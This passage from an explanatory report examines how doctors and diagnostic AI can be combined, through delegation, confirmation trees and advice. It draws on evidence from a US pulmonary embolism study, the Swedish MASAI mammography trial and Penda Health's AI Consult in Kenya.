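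When the program treated radiologists' time as free, it chose a radiologist with AI in 69 of 130 decisions. When each reading cost two points, it did so in only seven. If a reading costs $10, two points is equivalent to valuing a completely wrong answer at $500. With even a modest cost for time, this analysis leads to the same conclusion as the earlier one, that few cases should go to a radiologist with AI.

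The benefit of involving radiologists also differed between the two findings. For airspace opacity, the AI alone scored 69.7 out of 100, while the program's free choice among the three options scored 79.5. For cardiomediastinal abnormality, both scored 76.8, even though radiologists took part in 51 of those 65 decisions, so their involvement didn't measurably improve the score. A hospital might therefore do best to delegate some findings entirely to the AI and others hardly at all.

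These scores are imprecise because they come from only 65 test X-rays. In the same paper's test on house prices, the gain disappeared in one of three random divisions of the data. The X-ray test should also be repeated with different random divisions before a hospital relies on the result.

### Comparing the arrangements

No experiment has compared the tree, delegation and AI advice on the same patients. A hypothetical example shows what the answer would depend on. In it, doctors are again right in 70% of cases and the AI in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. The AI is confident about 60 of every 100 patients and right about 57 of them. It is unsure about the other 40 and right about 23.

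| Arrangement | Correct diagnoses per 100 patients | Doctors' readings per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 70 | 100 |
| Doctor with AI advice, used as in the ten data sets | 75 | 100 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 |
| Confirmation tree for everyone | 83 | 138 |
| AI when confident, doctor alone otherwise | 85 | 40 |
| AI when confident, confirmation tree otherwise | 86 | 59 |

Delegation is more accurate than the tree here and takes less than a third of the doctors' time, because it uses doctors only where the AI is weak. Adding the tree for the uncertain cases raises accuracy a little.

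The advantage depends on doctors doing well on the cases where the AI's confidence is low. If doctors also found those cases hard and got only 55% of them right, delegating them to a doctor would give 79 correct diagnoses, one fewer than the AI alone. The advantage also depends on the AI's confidence reliably predicting its errors. A hospital that lacks evidence on either point has more reason to choose the tree, which needs no confidence cut-off and checks every AI answer against a doctor's.

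### Training an AI to cover what doctors miss

Developers usually train an AI to be as accurate as possible by itself, but that doesn't necessarily make it the most useful to a doctor. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 out of 100 patients correctly, and a hospital can choose between two programs.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the doctor is right (70 patients) | 68 | 50 |
| Right where the doctor is wrong (30 patients) | 12 | 24 |
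| Accuracy alone | 80% | 74% |
| Most the pair could get right | 82 | 94 |
| Disagreements with the doctor | 14 | 44 |

Program B is less accurate than program A but corrects twice as many of the doctor's errors. If the second doctor in a confirmation tree were right in 70% of disputes, the tree would give about 81 correct diagnoses with B and about 78 with A, but B would need three times as many tiebreaks. B could be the worse choice for a doctor who handles advice poorly, because it contradicts the doctor's correct diagnoses ten times as often.

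Delegation makes specialisation easier, because the AI's mistakes on cases it passes to a doctor do no harm. In a method called learning to defer, developers train the diagnostic program together with the rule that determines which cases go to a doctor. The program can then specialise in cases where it can be more accurate than a doctor, even if it becomes worse at the others. Training it this way requires doctors' answers as well as correct diagnoses for the training cases, and doctors' answers are expensive to collect.

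Such an AI would also suit only doctors who make the mistakes it was trained to cover. A program built around junior radiologists' errors might add little for specialists, and doctors who learned from it would gradually stop making those errors, so developers would have to keep measuring what doctors miss. Still, there is a good case for training explicitly for the error pattern that complementarity requires, because *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* found in forecasting that ordinary training does not reliably produce it.

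### Who answers for the diagnosis?

Besides accuracy and cost, accountability is a reason to involve a doctor. Berger and colleagues argue that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can bear legal and ethical responsibility for a decision. They also note that the European AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. The confirmation tree fits this demand well, because at least one doctor supports every final diagnosis. Delegating cases to the AI alone does not, and the most accurate policy for airspace opacity would leave about half of cases without a doctor's decision.

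Requiring a doctor's approval sacrifices more accuracy as AI improves. With doctors who are right in 70% of cases and an AI that is right in 95%, the tree is right in only 89%, which would mean six more errors per 100 patients than with the AI alone. Some patients might accept that in return for having a person who can explain the decision and answer for it, while others would prefer the more accurate diagnosis.

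A doctor's approval is also a weak safeguard if the doctor can't tell when the AI is wrong. The doctor then takes the blame for errors they have little power to prevent. A named doctor could instead be responsible for the delegation policy, including its cut-offs and regular checks on a sample of the AI's decisions. That doctor would be accountable without reading every scan, but the law in many places may not accept this as a substitute for a doctor's decision on each patient.

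Breast screening programmes may not have to choose between combining answers and dividing cases. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram independently, so an AI could replace one of them and a doctor would still approve every result.

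## Do the gains appear in hospitals?

Some of the gains appear in routine care. A Swedish breast screening programme found more cancers with far fewer readings when it used AI, and independent doctors judged that clinicians in Kenya made better diagnoses with AI. It is less clear whether patients ended up healthier. A study of US radiologists looking for blood clots shows how their use of AI changed over several years, but does not yet show whether AI made them more accurate.

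### What changes outside an experiment

Disease is much rarer in screening than in most experiments. Suppose an AI flags 90% of women with breast cancer and 5% of women without it. In an experiment where half of the women have cancer, about 95% of its flags are right. In a screening programme where 6 in every 1,000 women have cancer, it flags about 5 of those 6 and about 50 of the others, so only about one flag in ten is right. A radiologist who trusted the AI's flags equally in both settings would badly misjudge them in at least one.

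Workload differs too. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists who read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. A tired radiologist might gain more from a second opinion, or might check it less carefully.

Doctors in hospitals can also be held legally liable for their mistakes. If a doctor overrules an AI flag that turns out to be right, the hospital's records may show it. This gives doctors a reason to agree with the AI even when they doubt it.

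Hospitals also use an AI for years, and the doctors, patients and software can all change in that time. When 12 sites in England's health service tried Google's mammography AI, their data differed enough from the earlier test data that the threshold needed adjusting, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment. Many patients in primary care recover even when the diagnosis is wrong, so even a large improvement in diagnosis may have little effect on their health.

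### Five years of AI for blood clots in the lungs

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 CT scans of patients with a suspected embolism. At eight sites of a US hospital system, 389 radiologists read these scans between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced an AI at different times between August 2019 and July 2022, and about 63,000 of the scans came after its introduction.

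When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an alert with a heat map. But the typical radiologist got 99.7% of alerts after opening the scan. The AI therefore worked mostly as a second opinion during the reading, rather than as a way to get urgent scans read sooner.

Radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. However, the gap could arise even if radiologists trusted both kinds of result equally, because only about 10% of the scans showed a clot. Suppose two radiologists read the same scans separately, and each detects 90% of clots and correctly clears 98% of scans without one. If their errors are unrelated, the second will agree with 97% of the first's negative results but only 75% of the positive ones.

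Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% in the second, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They may have learned from patients' outcomes that the AI was usually right, or they may have developed automation bias and stopped checking its results carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may have encouraged radiologists to agree with the AI to avoid missed diagnoses and liability.

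The rejection rate alone can't distinguish learning from automation bias. In the hypothetical example below, the AI flags 100 scans each year, 85 of them correctly.

| | Correct flags rejected | Wrong flags rejected | Right decisions by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 12 | 79 |
| Second year, after learning | 1 | 11 | 95 |
| Second year, with automation bias | 7 | 5 | 83 |

Rejections fall from 30 to 12 in both versions of the second year. Radiologists who have learned still catch most of the AI's mistakes, while those with automation bias accept ten wrong flags instead of three. The biased radiologists' overall accuracy still rises because most of the flags are correct, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy might not notice the problem.

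To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know which flags were wrong. Specialists could re-read a sample of each year's flagged scans, including those where radiologists had accepted the flag, without seeing the AI's output. If radiologists accepted more of the wrong flags over time, that would suggest automation bias. Researchers could also hide the AI's output on a random sample of scans to see what radiologists diagnose without it.

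Repeat scans provide a little evidence of this kind. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected the AI's flag. In 31% of these cases, the radiologist and the AI both found a clot on the second scan. Some of these clots may have been present on the first scan, but a new clot can also form between scans. The percentages are also consistent with a group of only 26 patients.

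### Speed and deaths after the AI arrived

The average time from ordering a scan to the diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the AI and 3.72 hours after. This includes the wait for the scan, so it is a poor measure of how long radiologists spent reading. The average radiologist read 5.3 of these scans a month before the AI and 10.4 after. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the AI may have made the work more efficient, but acknowledge that changes in staffing could also explain the increase. There were 309 radiologists reading these scans before the AI and 187 after, so each may simply have taken a larger share. Ten scans a month is also probably a small part of a radiologist's work.

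Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged. This is true of deaths within a year of a patient's first scan, which were 11.7% before the AI and 11.8% after. But deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, more than chance would usually produce. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%, so the comparison is poor evidence of whether the AI was harmful or safe.

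The staggered rollout should allow a fairer comparison, because on many dates some sites had the AI while others did not. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the rollout to estimate the AI's effect on radiologists' skill and patients' health. The comparison will be limited, though, because the three sites that did 75% of the scans all started using the AI within two weeks of each other.

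### MASAI: AI in breast screening

The strongest evidence from routine care comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

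In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Unlike the policies for dividing chest X-rays between radiologists and AI, this arrangement never left a case to the AI alone.

The radiologists saw the risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues intended it to make them more alert to cancer in high-risk mammograms and less likely to raise false alarms in low-risk ones. For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had instructions to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading.

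The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The radiologists had missed some of these cancers. The last three rows of the table show these results, which come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

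| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms, per 1,000 women | 14.6 | 14.5 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. This is good evidence that the programme could cut nearly half of its readings without missing many more cancers, but not that AI reduced interval cancers.

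The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, so unless the difference is due to chance, most of the extra cancers would otherwise have gone undetected for at least two years. Finding them early could save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Detecting those would be overdiagnosis, even though it raises measured sensitivity.

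Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes this pattern as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The next screening round would provide a better test, because women whose cancers the AI had helped to find early should have fewer left to find.

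The gain may have grown over time, though the change could be chance. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, 6.1 cancers per 1,000 were found with AI and 5.1 without. Together with the final figures, these rates imply roughly 7.2 and 4.6 among the remaining women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it more, but this can't explain why the rate fell in the group without AI.

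### Was it the advice or the division of work?

MASAI tested a whole workflow, so it can't show which part led to the extra cancers being detected. The marks may have drawn attention to cancers that radiologists would have overlooked, and the scores may have made them look harder at the right mammograms. Radiologists were also told to recall women with the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Sorting the mammograms also changed how many readings each one received.

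Separating the effects of advice and sorting would take a trial with four groups.

| Group | Number of readers | AI scores and marks visible |
|---|---|---|
| Standard screening | Two for every mammogram | No |
| Sorting only | One or two, depending on the AI's score | No |
| Advice only | Two for every mammogram | Yes |
| Both, as in MASAI | One or two, depending on the AI's score | Yes |

In the group with sorting only, the number of readers would still reveal something about the score, unless the first reader didn't know whether a second would follow.

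Other research suggests that AI can find more cancers without giving radiologists advice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* replaced the second reader with Google's AI in a simulation on past mammograms from England's health service. Detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%. The simulation used a different AI and different patients from MASAI, so we can't conclude that advice accounts for the rest of MASAI's 29% increase.

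Despite the instruction, the radiologists in MASAI recalled only 39% of the women whose AI scores were in the top 1%. Rejecting most of these flags was probably sensible because cancer is rare, and it helps explain why false alarms did not increase.

The result also doesn't rule out the danger seen in the eye-tracking study, where readers missed more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked. An AI can cause some misses and still help overall if it prevents more. Invasive lobular cancer can be hard to see on a mammogram. Screening found 31 of these cancers with AI and 40 without, a difference that is worth following but could be chance.

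### An AI that interrupts only when it sees a problem

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. They treat patients with almost every kind of complaint. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's experience with a tool called AI Consult, which shows that a lot can depend on when advice appears.

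In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then made the tool run automatically. Penda first considered having the tool check the record when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward changing it.

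The final version checks the record whenever a clinician completes an important part, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means there are no concerns, and a yellow bell means there is optional advice. A red alert opens on the screen, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can still reject the advice. Clinicians therefore commit to an answer first, as in some of the experiments on order, but they only have to read advice when the AI detects a serious problem.

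In early 2025, Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. For the others, the AI ran in the background and recorded its alerts without showing them. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with the AI still flagging a serious problem, so the visible alerts were making little difference.

Penda responded by coaching clinicians and appointing respected colleagues to promote the tool. Penda also told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

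| Reduction in errors with the tool | Before active coaching (95% confidence interval) | During active coaching (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6% to 17%) | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 13% (7% to 18%) |

Coaching probably helped, but the table can't prove it because Penda also made the tool faster in the first month, clinicians gained experience, and the intervals overlap. Randomly choosing which clinicians received coaching would have given a clearer answer.

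Errors in history-taking and examination fell the most, by 32%. Experiments with written cases can't measure this benefit because they fix the facts in advance. In a clinic, an AI can prompt the clinician to ask another question or take a missing measurement.

The clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check of any part of the record fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among those without the tool. General changes over time are therefore unlikely to explain the drop. But the AI judged the records, so clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts.

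The physicians who scored errors didn't know which visits had involved the tool, but they too saw only the written record. If the AI prompted a clinician to write down a symptom they had already considered, the care would look better without having changed. OpenAI, which makes the language model behind the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The randomised trial of patients' outcomes

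A later trial in the same clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

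Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others.

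The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but a realistic benefit might be smaller. Suppose the tool prevents 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits, about as many as in the first study, and that one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure. The tool would then prevent about three failures per 1,000 patients. That is within the trial's estimated range, from 13 fewer failures to one more.

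Independent family physicians again rated the AI group's records more highly, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high as in the other group. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, and the language model cost about four cents per patient.

Clinicians still neglected much of the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians judged the clinicians' response justified in only 28%. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, and they suggest that uneven use may have weakened its effect on patients.

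Earlier use of the tool may also have narrowed the difference. The trial began four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult recently. If they had learned from it to avoid common mistakes, their patients would have benefited too.

### Do the experimental findings hold up?

The Kenyan results support the finding that people often give good advice too little weight. The embolism study suggests that this can change, since radiologists rejected less than half as many flags in the second year as in the first. Single-session experiments may therefore overstate automation neglect and understate automation bias.

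MASAI's seemingly much better result doesn't contradict the experiment with 227 radiologists, in which AI brought no average gain, because the two studies made different comparisons. The experiment compared one radiologist with and without an older AI, while MASAI mostly compared one radiologist who had AI with two who did not. Radiologists in MASAI also didn't have to combine two probabilities, which those in the experiment did poorly.

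None of the four studies of routine care tested whether doctors count the same evidence twice, or whether a different form of advice or explanation would have worked better. They also did not establish complementarity, because they did not compare the doctor and AI together with the AI alone. MASAI's researchers could make a rough comparison, because they already have the AI's risk scores and two years of follow-up. They could calculate how many cancers the AI would have found if it had recalled as many women as the radiologists did. This comparison would somewhat favour the radiologists, because women whom only the AI would have recalled did not have the follow-up tests that confirm a cancer.
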